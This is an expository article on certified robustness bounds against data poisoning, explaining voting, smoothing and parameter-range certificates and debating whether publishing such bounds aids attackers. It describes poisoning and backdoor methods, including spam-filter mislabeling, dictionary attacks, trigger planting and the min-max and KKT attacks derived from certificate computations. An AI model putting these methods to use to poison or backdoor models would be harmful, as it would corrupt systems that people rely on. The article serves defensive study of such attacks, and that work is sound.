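# Whether publishing certified robustness bounds against data poisoning helps attackers or defenders

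## Data poisoning, certified bounds and the dispute over publishing them

Data poisoning is tampering with the data a machine learning model learns from in order to change how the trained model behaves. A training procedure fits the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to a collection of examples called the training data. In most applications, each example has a label, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. Anyone who can add examples or change existing labels therefore has some influence over how the model behaves.

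Researchers have found ways to prove limits on that influence. A poisoning certificate is a proof that no attacker who changes at most a stated number of training examples can alter a given prediction. Researchers develop these certificates for defenders. But a certificate guarantees nothing against an attacker who changes more examples than the stated number, and researchers disagree about whether it is wise to let attackers know that number.

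### Poisoning and its aims

Spam filters are the clearest example, because much of their training data comes from the people who send and receive mail. When a user clicks "not spam", the message may join the training data as an example of legitimate mail. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview drawn from his anti-abuse work at Google, Bursztein (2018) reported that advanced spammer groups regularly exploit this by marking spam as "not spam" in bulk. He counted at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

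*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims of poisoning attacks. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack changes the output on chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. A backdoor attack makes the model err whenever a hidden trigger pattern appears in an input and work normally otherwise. NIST, the US standards institute, used nearly the same headings in its 2023 taxonomy of attacks, but called the untargeted kind "availability poisoning".

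In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried an untargeted and a targeted attack on SpamBayes, a popular free spam filter. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate training messages, then combines the scores of the most telling words to classify each message. For the untargeted attack, the researchers wrote messages that contained an entire English dictionary. The victim correctly labels these messages as spam and trains the filter on them, which shifts the scores of thousands of ordinary words towards spam. With 101 of these messages in a training set of about 10,000, accuracy fell so far that most users would have gained nothing from keeping the filter.

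The targeted attack needs some knowledge of the victim's mail. A contractor who wants a rival's bid filtered out sends the victim spam containing words the bid probably includes, such as the rival's name, products and staff. Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000 and targeted 20 legitimate messages. An attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in each target changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

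They did not plant a trigger, but a spammer could do so by having many accounts report as "not spam" a batch of messages that all contain the same odd string of characters. He would then put that string into the mail he wants delivered. Everyone else's mail would arrive as before, so nobody would have much reason to look. A backdoor attacker therefore changes both the training data and the input when the model is used, and a certificate against backdoors has to allow for both changes.

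### What the attacker may do

A claim that a model resists poisoning means little without a threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker can do. The OECD, summarising a later edition of the NIST taxonomy, lists the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge of the learning process among the taxonomy's dimensions.

The most important measure of an attacker's capabilities here is the poison budget, the largest number (or share) of training examples that the attacker can change. What counts as a change varies. In what Sosnin and colleagues call a bounded attack, the attacker picks up to *n* examples and alters the content and label of each within fixed limits. The simplest case is flipping the labels on existing messages. In an unbounded attack, the attacker adds or removes up to *n* examples with any content. A certificate against 100 flipped labels therefore does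 not protect against 100 new messages. Counting messages can also make a large attack look small. In the version of the dictionary attack built from newsgroup vocabulary, 204 attack messages made up only about 2% of the training set but contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original messages together.

Operators also have some control over an attacker's poisoning budget. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, so that an attacker needs many accounts to add many poisoned examples.

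Many certificates assume a white-box attacker, who knows the training data, the model and the training procedure. Sosnin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows all of this, including the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. Such attackers do not have to exist for the proof to be useful, because a proof that holds against the best-informed attacker also holds against every other attacker with the same budget. The proof's validity therefore does not depend on secrecy, and reading it does not help an attacker break it. If publication does harm, it must be through what attackers can infer about the cases the proof does not cover.

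### Two bounds on one quantity

Suppose the filter classifies a bank notice as legitimate. Let $r^*$ be the smallest number of training messages that an attacker must change, within the threat model, to make the filter classify it as spam. Attackers and defenders would both like to know $r^*$. Usually neither does, but they can bound it from above and below.

If an attacker finds 40 changes that flip the filter's verdict, then $r^*$ is at most 40, though a cleverer attacker may manage with fewer. Proving that $r^*$ is at least 13 means showing that no 12 changes can flip the verdict. This is harder because the proof has to cover every attack, including those nobody has thought of. Trying them all is infeasible, since there are about $2 \times 10^{39}$ ways to choose which 12 messages out of 10,000 to relabel.

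The largest budget for which the prediction is provably safe is its certified radius. Writing $r$ for the radius and $a$ for the number of changes in the best known attack,

$$r < r^* \le a.$$

The certificate puts a lower bound on the poison an attacker needs, and the successful attack puts an upper bound on the same quantity. For the bank notice the line looks like this:

```
number of changed training messages

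0 ............ 12 | 13 .................. 39 | 40 ............>
   proved safe    |  no proof, no attack     |  an attack works
```

*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pair of bounds for test-time attacks, which alter an input to the finished model and leave the training data unchanged. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, applied the idea to poisoning. They certified graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them (such as citations between scientific papers), and then attacked the same models to measure the gap between the two bounds. Their budget measures how far the attacker may shift each example, whereas the line above counts examples, but the same reasoning applies. The bounds were nearly equal for small shifts and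 further apart for larger ones.

A gap can arise because the attack is clumsy or because the proof is pessimistic, and an outsider can't tell which. If the true $r^*$ for the bank notice is 31, the filter withstands any 30 changes, but the proof covers only 12. Such a certificate is sound, because everything it guarantees is true, but incomplete, because the model may withstand more changes than anyone has proved. Sosnin and colleagues describe their 2024 certificates as sound but potentially incomplete. Their method computes a range for each parameter wide enough to contain every model that poisoned training could produce. The ranges also contain many models that it could not produce, and the certificate has to hold for the worst model in the ranges.

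An exact certificate gives the largest number of changes a model is guaranteed to withstand. For the bank notice this radius would be 30, and anyone who read it would know that some set of 31 changes succeeds. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first exact certificates for models trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters in small steps. They worked only with linear models. On a synthetic set of 100 training points, with an hour of computing for each problem, they could establish the exact worst case for at most five flipped labels. For six or more, they obtained valid but incomplete bounds. Certificates for neural networks of practical size are therefore likely to be incomplete.

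The earlier incomplete methods certified nothing in any setting of the 2026 experiments, which the authors attribute to the small datasets. A model with a certified radius of zero may therefore be fragile, or it may be robust but the method too weak to prove it.

Papers usually summarise their certificates as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that are provably safe at a given budget. If the filter sorts 900 of 1,000 test messages correctly, and 640 of those have a certified radius of at least 12, its certified accuracy at a budget of 12 is 64%. This is a lower bound on its accuracy under attack, and known attacks give an upper bound. If the best known attack with 12 changes reduces accuracy to 80%, the worst possible attack with 12 changes would leave it between 64% and 80%.

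### What there is to publish

"Publishing the bound" can refer to any of five things, and they would put quite different material into an attacker's hands.

1. The method, meaning the mathematical argument and the algorithm that turn a training set and a threat model into a bound.
2. The code that carries out the computation. Gosch and colleagues released theirs together with datasets and configuration files.
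3. Aggregate results, such as a certified accuracy of 64% against 12 changed messages.
4. Bounds for single inputs: a radius of 12 for the bank notice, 3 for a certain newsletter.
5. The worst-case attack itself, that is, the poisoned training set that does the most damage. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues print pictures of some. One marks the 50 training examples, out of 320 in a public dataset on diabetes, whose altered labels keep the training from settling down.

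Even an exact radius of 30 does not identify the 31 messages that an attacker would have to change. But anyone who has the code, the training data and the details of the training run can compute unpublished bounds, and for a very small model perhaps the worst-case attack as well.

Whose model the bound describes matters just as much. Researchers usually report bounds on a benchmark, a public dataset on which a field compares its methods. Gosch and colleagues used a network of scientific papers and one drawn from Wikipedia; Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues used, among others, a dataset of iris flower measurements. No one relies on the resulting models, so there is nobody to attack. An operator who publishes a bound for a filter in daily use describes a real target, with training data that outsiders may be able to reach.

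A benchmark figure also doesn't carry over to such a target. The exact certificates of 2026 hold for one training run, with one set of starting values and one ordering of the data. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a critique of certification research in general, that the standard image benchmarks are too uniform for results on them to transfer reliably to other data. They also judge that certification projects are still at a low level of technological readiness, which suggests that few operators have a bound to publish yet.

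An attack tested on a benchmark can also threaten deployed systems. Nelson and colleagues ran their attacks on a public research corpus of email, but the filter they attacked had over 700,000 downloads, and other filters used the same learning algorithm. The percentages they reported are specific to that corpus, but sending someone emails filled with dictionary words would work elsewhere.

### The dispute

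Gosch and colleagues, who published a method, code and benchmark results, grant that knowledge of a model's worst-case performance "can be used for good but potentially also by malicious actors", but they judge that the gain in safety outweighs the risk. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen and colleagues urge model owners to keep certificates strictly confidential, because certificates helped an attacker in their experiments. Those experiments concerned test-time certificates, though they extend the warning to certificates against backdoors and other attacks. In a 2025 paper, Cullen and colleagues repeated that only people with trusted access to a model should see its certificates, and also called for certification software that is open to audit. Neither group, then, wants to suppress the mathematics or the programs. Cullen and colleagues worry mainly about bounds released alongside a deployed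 model's predictions, and Gosch and colleagues released no bounds of that sort. The remaining dispute is over whether poisoning bounds call for the same caution as test-time bounds, and whether that caution should extend to aggregate figures and worst-case training sets.

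## How a certified bound is computed and what each published figure reveals

What a bound reveals depends on how it is calculated. Some certificates let a reader use the radius to infer unpublished facts about the model, while in others the radius mostly reflects how loose the proof is. The voting method Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) is the easiest to follow, and its arithmetic is simple enough to work forwards to the radius or backwards from it.

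### A certificate from counting votes

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposes dividing the training data among many small models and letting them vote. Suppose the operator of a spam filter has 10,000 training messages and chooses 220 parts. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns any message into a number, assigns each message to one part, so each part has about 45 messages. The operator trains one model on each part, and the filter gives the verdict with the most votes.

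The hash depends only on the message, so an attacker who inserts a message can't push other messages into different parts. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed. With these precautions, inserting or deleting one message changes one part, and so at most one vote.

Keeping the parts separate matters a great deal. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines ordinary bagging, an older technique that draws a random subset of the data for each model, so one example can land in several subsets. On a public banking dataset, with 20 models and a poison budget of two, ordinary bagging certified no predictions. When a hash assigned the examples, 9,009 of 10,000 predictions were still certified.

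Let $v_1$ be the number of votes for the winning class and $v_2$ the number for the runner-up. The worst thing one altered model can do is switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After $\rho$ insertions or deletions, the gap is therefore still at least $v_1 - v_2 - 2\rho$. If the tie-break rule favours the winner, it keeps its place as long as this number is at least 0. If the rule favours the runner-up, the number must be at least 1. Writing $t$ for that 0 or 1, the certified radius is

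$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{v_1 - v_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

Suppose 140 models vote that a bank notice is legitimate and 80 vote that it is spam, a gap of 60. If ties go to "legitimate", the radius is 30, because thirty changes can at worst produce a tie at 110 votes each, and the notice is still classified as legitimate. If ties go to "spam", the radius is 59/2 rounded down, or 29.

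These figures count insertions and deletions. Rewriting a message usually changes its hash, so the old version leaves one part and the new version joins another. This changes two models, so Levine and Feizi count a replacement as a deletion plus an insertion. A radius of 30 therefore covers only 15 rewritten messages. For attackers who can only change labels, they built a variant that assigns each example to a part without using its label. A flipped label then changes one part, and each model can also learn from all the other examples with their labels removed.

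The guarantee extends to backdoors provided that the trigger has no effect on a model trained on unpoisoned data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out.

### Working backwards from the radius

Anyone who sees the vote counts can compute the radius. If the filter displays "140 of 220 models" as a confidence score, publishing the radius reveals nothing new. An operator who wants to keep the radius secret has to hide the vote counts too.

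The calculation also works in reverse. A radius of 30 means that $v_1 - v_2 - t$ is 60 or 61, so the winner leads by between 60 and 62 votes. With many classes the reader learns little more, because the other votes could be divided in many ways. A spam filter has only two classes, and here their counts must add up to 220, so the gap must be even. A reader who knows the number of parts and that ties go to "legitimate" can work out the exact vote, 140 to 80.

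The radius and the vote totals don't show which model voted for which class, which an attacker would want to know. To overturn the verdict, he has to switch at least 31 of the 140 models that voted "legitimate", so a message that lands in one of the other 80 parts doesn't help him. He can use the hash function to work out where each message will land, but he needs the individual votes to choose which parts to target, and he needs messages that can switch the models trained on them.

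The certificate assumes the attacker has all of this. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that an attacker who changes anything in a model's training subset controls that model completely. In practice, one bad message among 45 may well leave the model's vote unchanged. The true threshold for the bank notice could therefore be well above 31, depending on how easily one example sways one small model.

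### The 2020 results and what has improved

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They summarised each result by the largest budget at which the model was still provably right on at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Budget at which half the test images are certified | Accuracy without attack |
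|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% |

A radius cannot exceed half the number of parts, so a large radius needs many parts, which leaves each model less training data. With 3,000 parts, each MNIST model trains on about 20 digits and alone classifies just under half of the test digits correctly, but the models' combined vote is 93% accurate. Photographs are harder to learn from so few examples, and splitting CIFAR-10 into 250 parts instead of 50 reduced both the accuracy and the certified budget. A budget of nine images is about one in 5,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

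To their knowledge, these were the first certificates of their kind against arbitrary insertions and deletions. Two papers improved on them in 2022. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* extended the voting scheme. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi) kept DPA's voting rule but improved the small models by training them on automatically altered copies of the images, a standard technique called data augmentation. On CIFAR-10 the models then needed half as much data to reach the same accuracy, so the researchers could use twice as many parts, and the budget DPA could withstand roughly doubled. On a dataset of German traffic signs it more than tripled.

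The published bound rose between 2020 and 2022 because the defence improved, while the attacker's side of the problem stayed the same. Anyone who still judges this kind of defence by the figure of nine images will underestimate it.

### Two other routes to a bound

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, also certify a vote, but their models all see the same examples and differ only in the labels. Imagine flipping every training label with probability $q$, training a model on the result, and repeating this over and over. Let $p$ be the share of models that vote for the winning class. If an attacker flips $r$ labels beforehand, the mix of randomly relabelled datasets shifts only a little, because the random flips would often have produced the same datasets anyway. A large majority survives a small shift. For two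 classes, the prediction is safe whenever

$$r \le \frac{-\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\log\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

With $q = 0.3$, a majority of 99% certifies 4 flips, and a majority of 99.99% certifies 11. Rosenfeld (2020) explains for a general audience in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* that "the larger the margin, the larger the certified radius". A reader who knows $q$ can again estimate the vote share from the radius.

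Nobody could train that many models, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used linear classifiers, for which a formula can bound the vote share without sampling. Their classifier was provably right on half of the CIFAR-10 test images at 175 flipped labels. The label-only variant of DPA later reached 392 flipped labels by the same measure.

Their bound is pessimistic for three reasons. The formula gives only a lower limit on $p$. The inequality above is also loose, and a slower calculation certifies about twice as many flips from the same vote share. The guarantee also has to hold for any learning method that produces that vote share, including methods more fragile than a linear classifier. Even so, when Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked their own defence, the number of flips their attacks needed followed the certified number reasonably well. For that classifier, a published radius would be a fair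 guide to the real threshold.

In 2024, Sosnin and colleagues computed a range for each model parameter, without using a vote or changing the original model. Each range starts as a single known value. For each batch of training examples, the method computes how far poisoned examples could push each parameter up or down and widens its range to match. For the next batch, it must allow for every possible poisoning of that batch combined with every parameter value already in the ranges, so the ranges widen again.

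Two shortcuts make the calculation practical but the bound loose. For each parameter, the method picks the examples in the batch that could push that parameter furthest, although the worst examples for one parameter are unlikely to be the worst for all the others. It also allows every parameter to reach its worst value at the same time, which no real attack could do. The error grows with each training step and, in deep networks, with each layer. To get useful guarantees, Sosnin and colleagues often had to use larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual. On household electricity data, their guarantees weakened as they made the network wider or deeper.

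In a comparison on MNIST with flipped labels, they found no setting in which their method beat DPA. But DPA needed 3,000 models. Their method certifies the one model that the operator already uses, and it typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. Their budget counts poisoned examples per batch rather than per dataset, another difference in units that a reader comparing published figures could miss.

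The gap in a voting certificate depends mainly on whether one example can really switch one small model, and longer training does not by itself widen it. With parameter ranges, the gap tends to grow throughout training. A radius of 12 from a vote shows how divided the models are, but the same radius from parameter ranges may depend more on the number of training steps than on how fragile the filter is. In that case, an attacker would learn less from it.

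### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang and colleagues ask how much poison any defence could tolerate on a given task. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which the most data-efficient learning method can predict a given input accurately, and let $N$ be the size of the training set. Their lethal dose conjecture states that no defence can tolerate more than

$$\Theta\!\left(\frac{N}{n}\right)$$

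poisoned examples and still predict that input accurately. The symbol $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". The attacker in the conjecture knows what clean data looks like and can both insert and remove examples.

Intuitively, if $n$ examples are just enough to learn the task and one training example in every $n$ is poisoned, a random sample of $n$ will contain one poisoned example on average. Suppose a filter needs at least 100 clean messages to recognise a bank notice and has 10,000 training messages. The limit would be some constant times 10,000/100, or 100.

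Wang and colleagues proved this relationship for three idealised tasks. The first is matching $k$ kinds of input to $k$ labels, one to one. Learning the matching takes on the order of $k$ examples, and poisoning about $1/k$ of the data defeats any defence. The second is memorising the labels of $m$ unrelated inputs, where the same holds with $m$ in place of $k$. In the third, the examples of each class form a round cloud around a centre. A method needs more examples to classify inputs closer to the boundary between classes, and it tolerates less poison there. Nobody has proved the conjecture for emails or photographs.

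If the conjecture is true, voting methods are close to the best possible. DPA with parts of $n$ examples has $N/n$ parts, so its radius is some fraction of $N/n$, and the conjectured limit scales the same way. With the most data-efficient small models, DPA's certified radius could therefore be within a constant factor of the true threshold.

One published result seemed to contradict this. In tests that accepted low accuracy, defences based on nearest neighbours, which label an input by the most similar training examples, had tolerated much more poison than DPA. When Wang and colleagues gave DPA small models that used the same measure of similarity, it performed about as well as those defences. This fits their explanation that the nearest-neighbour defences had a more data-efficient learner, not a better way of resisting poison. The gains from data augmentation also fit, but they show only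 that better learners raise the certified bound, not whether a ceiling exists.

The conjecture would matter to attackers even if nobody published a certificate. An outsider could estimate the rough scale of the threshold without any information from the operator, by training models on small clean samples to see how many examples the task needs and dividing the training set size by that number. This estimate does not replace a certificate, because the constant of proportionality is unknown. For the bank notice, true thresholds of 20 and 200 would both be compatible with "proportional to 100".

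### What researchers can certify in 2026

Most published certificates for images still concern small benchmarks, including those from a recent method designed to cover many kinds of attack at once. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) trains each small model on a random subset of the data and can add random noise to the images, the labels and the test input. Poisoning changes the probabilities of the resulting noisy datasets. The method bounds this change using f-divergences, which measure how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It then solves a small optimisation problem to determine whether a change of that size could overturn the models' vote.

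The framework lets the operator set separate limits on the number of poisoned examples, on how much the attacker may alter each image and label, and on the change to the test input. Earlier methods needed a new derivation for each combination. Setting separate limits can also give much stronger guarantees. On a version of MNIST with only ones and sevens, Rose and Oprea considered a backdoor attacker who could alter each image only slightly. An older method, which adds noise but trains on all the data, certified nothing useful beyond 0.5% poisoned images. Their method still certified over 45% of the test images when 2% of the training images, or about 260 of 13,007, were poisoned. The advantage disappears quickly as the permitted alteration grows. When they doubled it on the full MNIST set, the certificate was almost the same as one for an attacker who can alter the images without limit.

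The paper reports experiments only on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two-class versions of each. The experiments used 10,000 trained models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and the paper lists this amount of training as a limitation. The certificates hold with high probability, not certainty, because the vote is estimated from a sample of models.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends certificates to text generation, dividing the training data among several models as DPA does. It presents certificates for software agents that choose which tools to call, with 0.5% of the data poisoned. In another setting, it certifies what it calls validity in over 90% of cases, for outputs of at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a poisoning budget of nine. Against practical backdoor attacks, the defence cut the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

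Methods that analyse training itself are still limited to smaller problems. The largest example from Sosnin and colleagues in 2024 was a network that steers a car, and they certified only the retraining of its final layers. Sosnin and colleagues' exact certificates from 2026 are for linear models with very little data. Voting methods work with almost any kind of model because they use only its votes. Their main limits are the computation needed to run many models and the accuracy lost when each model is trained on a fraction of the data.

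### What curves, lists and collective certificates reveal

Papers usually plot certified accuracy against the poison budget and rarely print individual radii. A reader can subtract one point on the curve from another to see how many radii fall between them. If certified accuracy is 64% at a budget of 12 and 50% at a budget of 20, then for 14% of the test messages the filter is right and the radius is between 12 and 19. The value at a budget of zero is the accuracy without an attack. With DPA, the curve must reach zero once the budget exceeds half the number of parts, so its far end hints at the number of parts.

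The curve shows how common small radii are, but not which messages have them, so an attacker who wants one particular bank notice filtered out cannot learn from it whether that notice has a small radius. For an attacker who wants to reduce accuracy across the board, the curve shows how much poisoning the guarantees cover, although the real accuracy may remain high well beyond that point.

A list of radii for single inputs reveals much more. It ranks predictions by how much poison the operator can prove they withstand, so an attacker who is free to choose a target could start with the smallest radius. Some of the ranking is easy to guess without the list. For example, Wang and colleagues expect handwritten 1s to be less vulnerable than 6s, 8s and 9s, which look more alike. The list would save the attacker work in less obvious cases.

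Some researchers want users to see these figures. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* illustrates an agent that returns a certificate with its response, so that the user can decide how far to trust it. Such an agent would continuously publish per-input bounds for a model in use, the kind of release Cullen and colleagues warn against.

A list of radii can also make an attack look more damaging than it could be, because each radius assumes that the attacker uses the whole budget on that one input. Levine and Feizi say that their certified accuracy gives the attacker a separate budget for each test image. A real attacker has to choose one poisoned dataset for all test inputs, and the changes that flip one prediction may not affect another.

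A small example shows the difference. Five models vote on three legitimate messages, and each message passes by three votes to two:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank notice | legitimate | legitimate | legitimate | spam | spam |
| Newsletter | spam | spam | legitimate | legitimate | legitimate |
| Invoice | legitimate | legitimate | spam | legitimate | spam |

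Switching one "legitimate" vote is enough to overturn any one of these verdicts, so all three radii are zero. But a single poisoned example can't get all three messages filtered out, though the list suggests it could, because it corrupts only one model and no model voted "legitimate" on all three.

A collective certificate takes this into account by bounding the number of predictions that one poisoned dataset can change. Chen and colleagues computed such certificates for the banking dataset with 20 models and 10,000 test inputs. At a budget of one insertion or deletion, the per-input bounds allowed for 401 changed predictions and the collective certificate for 282, about 30% fewer. At a budget of five, the figures were 5,314 and 5,070, a difference of under 5%. The relative gap shrinks because a larger budget gives the attacker many more combinations of changes to choose from, and one of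 them is likely to overturn most of the vulnerable predictions together.

A single collective figure would be little use to an attacker with one target, since it reveals neither the weak predictions nor their margins. An attacker who wants to do widespread damage would get a more accurate estimate from it than from the sum of the per-input bounds. The collective figure is also much harder to compute. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues had to split the test set into small groups and add up the results, which gives a valid but looser bound. When the calculation finishes, it finds the set of models whose corruption would change the most predictions. The operator can publish only the number, but whoever runs the calculation also learns which parts of the training data an attacker should aim for.

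## Certificates whose computation also finds a strong attack

Some certificates are computed by searching through the datasets an attacker could produce, which yields both a bound and a poisoned dataset that does real damage. Voting certificates don't require anyone to create poisoned data, because they are computed by assuming that the attacker controls every model the poisoned data reaches.

### Approaching the worst case from both sides

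For the bank notice, the question was how many changes it takes to flip one verdict. The methods in this section fix the poison budget and ask how much damage an attacker can do with it. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of all training datasets the attacker could produce within the threat model, $M(D)$ the model that results from training on dataset $D$, and $J$ the damage, for instance the number of test messages the model gets wrong. The worst case is

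$$J^* = \max_{D \in \mathcal{T}} J\big(M(D)\big).$$

Anyone with the means to train the model can pick a dataset from $\mathcal{T}$, train on it and count the errors. That dataset is an attack, though perhaps a feeble one, and its error count can't be higher than $J^*$. A certificate is a number $U$ that provably no dataset in $\mathcal{T}$ can exceed, so

$$J\big(M(D)\big) \le J^* \le U.$$

For the harm done, the attack gives the lower bound and the certificate the upper bound. These were reversed on the line drawn for the bank notice, which measured the poison needed. With 12 changes, the best known attack on the filter left it right on 800 of 1,000 test messages, while the certificate guaranteed 640. Counted in errors, $J^*$ is therefore between 200 and 360. If better attacks and better proofs eventually met at 270, the attack that causes 270 errors would be the worst possible one and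 the certificate would be exact.

The maximisation is hard because it contains a second optimisation, training. The attacker chooses the data, training fits the parameters to that data, and the damage depends on the data only through those parameters. This is a bilevel problem, and in general nobody can solve such problems efficiently.

For small problems, general-purpose solvers can find the worst-case attack using a procedure called branch and bound. The solver divides the possible datasets into groups, for example those in which message 1 is poisoned and those in which it isn't. For each group it computes an upper limit on the damage, usually by solving an easier problem in which a message may be, say, half poisoned. If a group's limit is no higher than the damage from the best attack found so far, the solver discards the whole group. When no groups are left, the best attack found is the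 worst case.

The solver therefore uses the attack to reach its proof. Finding a stronger attack early lets it discard more groups, so people who want to compute certificates faster have a reason to write better attack searches.

### An outlier filter and its candidate attack

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied a defender who deletes suspicious training examples and then trains a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a flat boundary between two classes. Their attacker can add examples but can't alter existing ones. They reasoned that services take in new reviews and feedback all the time, whereas an attacker would have to break into the system to change stored data.

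The defender computes the average example of each class and deletes any example that lies too far from the average of its labelled class, either in overall distance or along the line joining the two averages. In the first version, the defender is an "oracle" who knows the true averages, so poison can't shift them. No real defender knows them, but if attacks get past the oracle, real defenders may be vulnerable too.

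Steinhardt and colleagues bound the damage using the loss, a number that is zero when the model is confidently right about an example and grows as its prediction gets worse. They first replace the loss on future test data with the loss on the clean training data, which is reasonable if there is plenty of data and the model does not overfit. Then they add the loss on the poisoned examples. Because a loss is never negative, an upper bound on the total is also an upper bound on the loss on the clean data.

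After this step the attacker is trying to raise exactly the number that training tries to lower. The researchers can then let the defender commit to a model first and the attacker respond to it. Moving second can only help the attacker, so the result is still an upper bound. His best response to a fixed model is also simple: find the one example that passes the filter and has the highest loss, and submit it over and over. For a model with parameters $\theta$, the bound is

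$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}L(\theta) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta; x, y),$$

where $n$ is the number of clean examples, $L(\theta)$ the total loss on them, $\epsilon$ the number of poisoned examples as a share of $n$, $\ell$ the loss on one example, and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of examples that pass the filter. Every choice of $\theta$ gives a valid bound, and the task is to find a low one.

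Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm finds the worst permitted example for the current model, adjusts the model in response, and repeats this once for every poisoned example in the budget. The lowest $U$ along the way is the certificate, and the list of worst examples is the candidate attack. For a fixed filter and the usual convex losses, they proved that the gap between the certificate and the loss the attack achieves shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. Both are measured by the loss on clean and poisoned training data together, which only approximates test error, so the certificate is somewhat weaker than a strict proof.

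The defender did well on two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 (only the ones and sevens from MNIST) and Dogfish (1,800 photographs of dogs and fish). Even when the poison amounted to 30% of the clean data, none of the attacks tested raised the test error above 4%, and the certified worst case was 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. The candidate attack produced by computing the certificate reached the upper bound on training loss almost exactly. It also did more damage than two existing kinds of attack, one that adjusts poisoned examples step by step and one that inserts copies of real examples with the wrong label, which made it the best attack on this defence at the time.

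Text was much easier to poison. IMDB is a set of 25,000 film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, with 89,527 distinct words. Adding 3% poison, or 750 reviews, raised the test error from 12% to 23% despite the oracle's filter. Most of the words have little to do with whether a review is favourable, so the attacker has many ways to make poisoned reviews that don't look like outliers.

The certificate for IMDB was also loose. The bound allowed fractional word counts, which real reviews can't have, so the attack had to be rounded to whole numbers. The rounded attack still worked well, even though the defender got only a weak guarantee from the same computation.

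The good results on images depended on the oracle. A real defender has to estimate the class averages from data that already contain the poison. With up to 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish. With 30%, their attack moved one average enough to rotate the line along which the filter measures distance, so the filter kept examples it would otherwise have deleted. The error rose to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish. The theorem about the shrinking gap does not cover this version of the defence, but the same algorithm still produced the attacks.

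### What the next attacks took from the certificate

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang treated their earlier algorithm purely as an attack. They renamed it "min-max-basic" and tested it against five outlier filters, including the two from 2017. One of the new filters trains a model on all the data and deletes the examples the model fits worst. This filter contained the attack on the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails for testing spam filters, where 3% poison (about 124 messages) raised the error from 3% to only 10%.

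The weakness arises because the bound counts the loss on the poisoned examples as damage, which leads the algorithm to look for examples with a high loss. When there is little poison, the model may fit the clean data and ignore the poisoned examples. Their loss then stays high, but they have little effect on how the model classifies other mail, and they stand out to a filter that looks for badly fitted examples.

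Koh and colleagues fixed this with decoy parameters. They first look for a model that makes many errors on the test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well. Then they restrict the algorithm to poisoned examples that this decoy would fit. Training moves the model towards the decoy, and the poison no longer looks unusual. The improved attack raised the error to 23.7% on Enron and 29.2% on IMDB, whichever of the five filters the defender used.

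The same paper presents two other attacks. The influence attack moves each poisoned example in the direction that most increases the test loss. The KKT attack starts from a decoy model and solves directly for poisoned examples that would make training produce that model.

| Attack | Builds on the 2017 certificate | Enron error with 3% poison | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | no | 18.3% | 286 minutes |
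| KKT | no | 22.5% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | yes | 23.7% | 28 minutes |

The min-max attack did the most damage, but by only about one percentage point, and results vary slightly between runs because word counts are rounded. The KKT attack did nearly as much damage in a small fraction of the time. Its main practical drawback is that, when there are many classes, it has to try many ways of dividing the poison among them. The min-max attack sets the division automatically, and on MNIST with all ten digits it raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7%.

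An attacker with the KKT attack would have lost very little on Enron if the 2017 method had stayed secret. The comparison doesn't show what outsiders would have found without the certificate, because the same people invented both methods. But the decisive idea, the decoy, has nothing to do with proving a bound.

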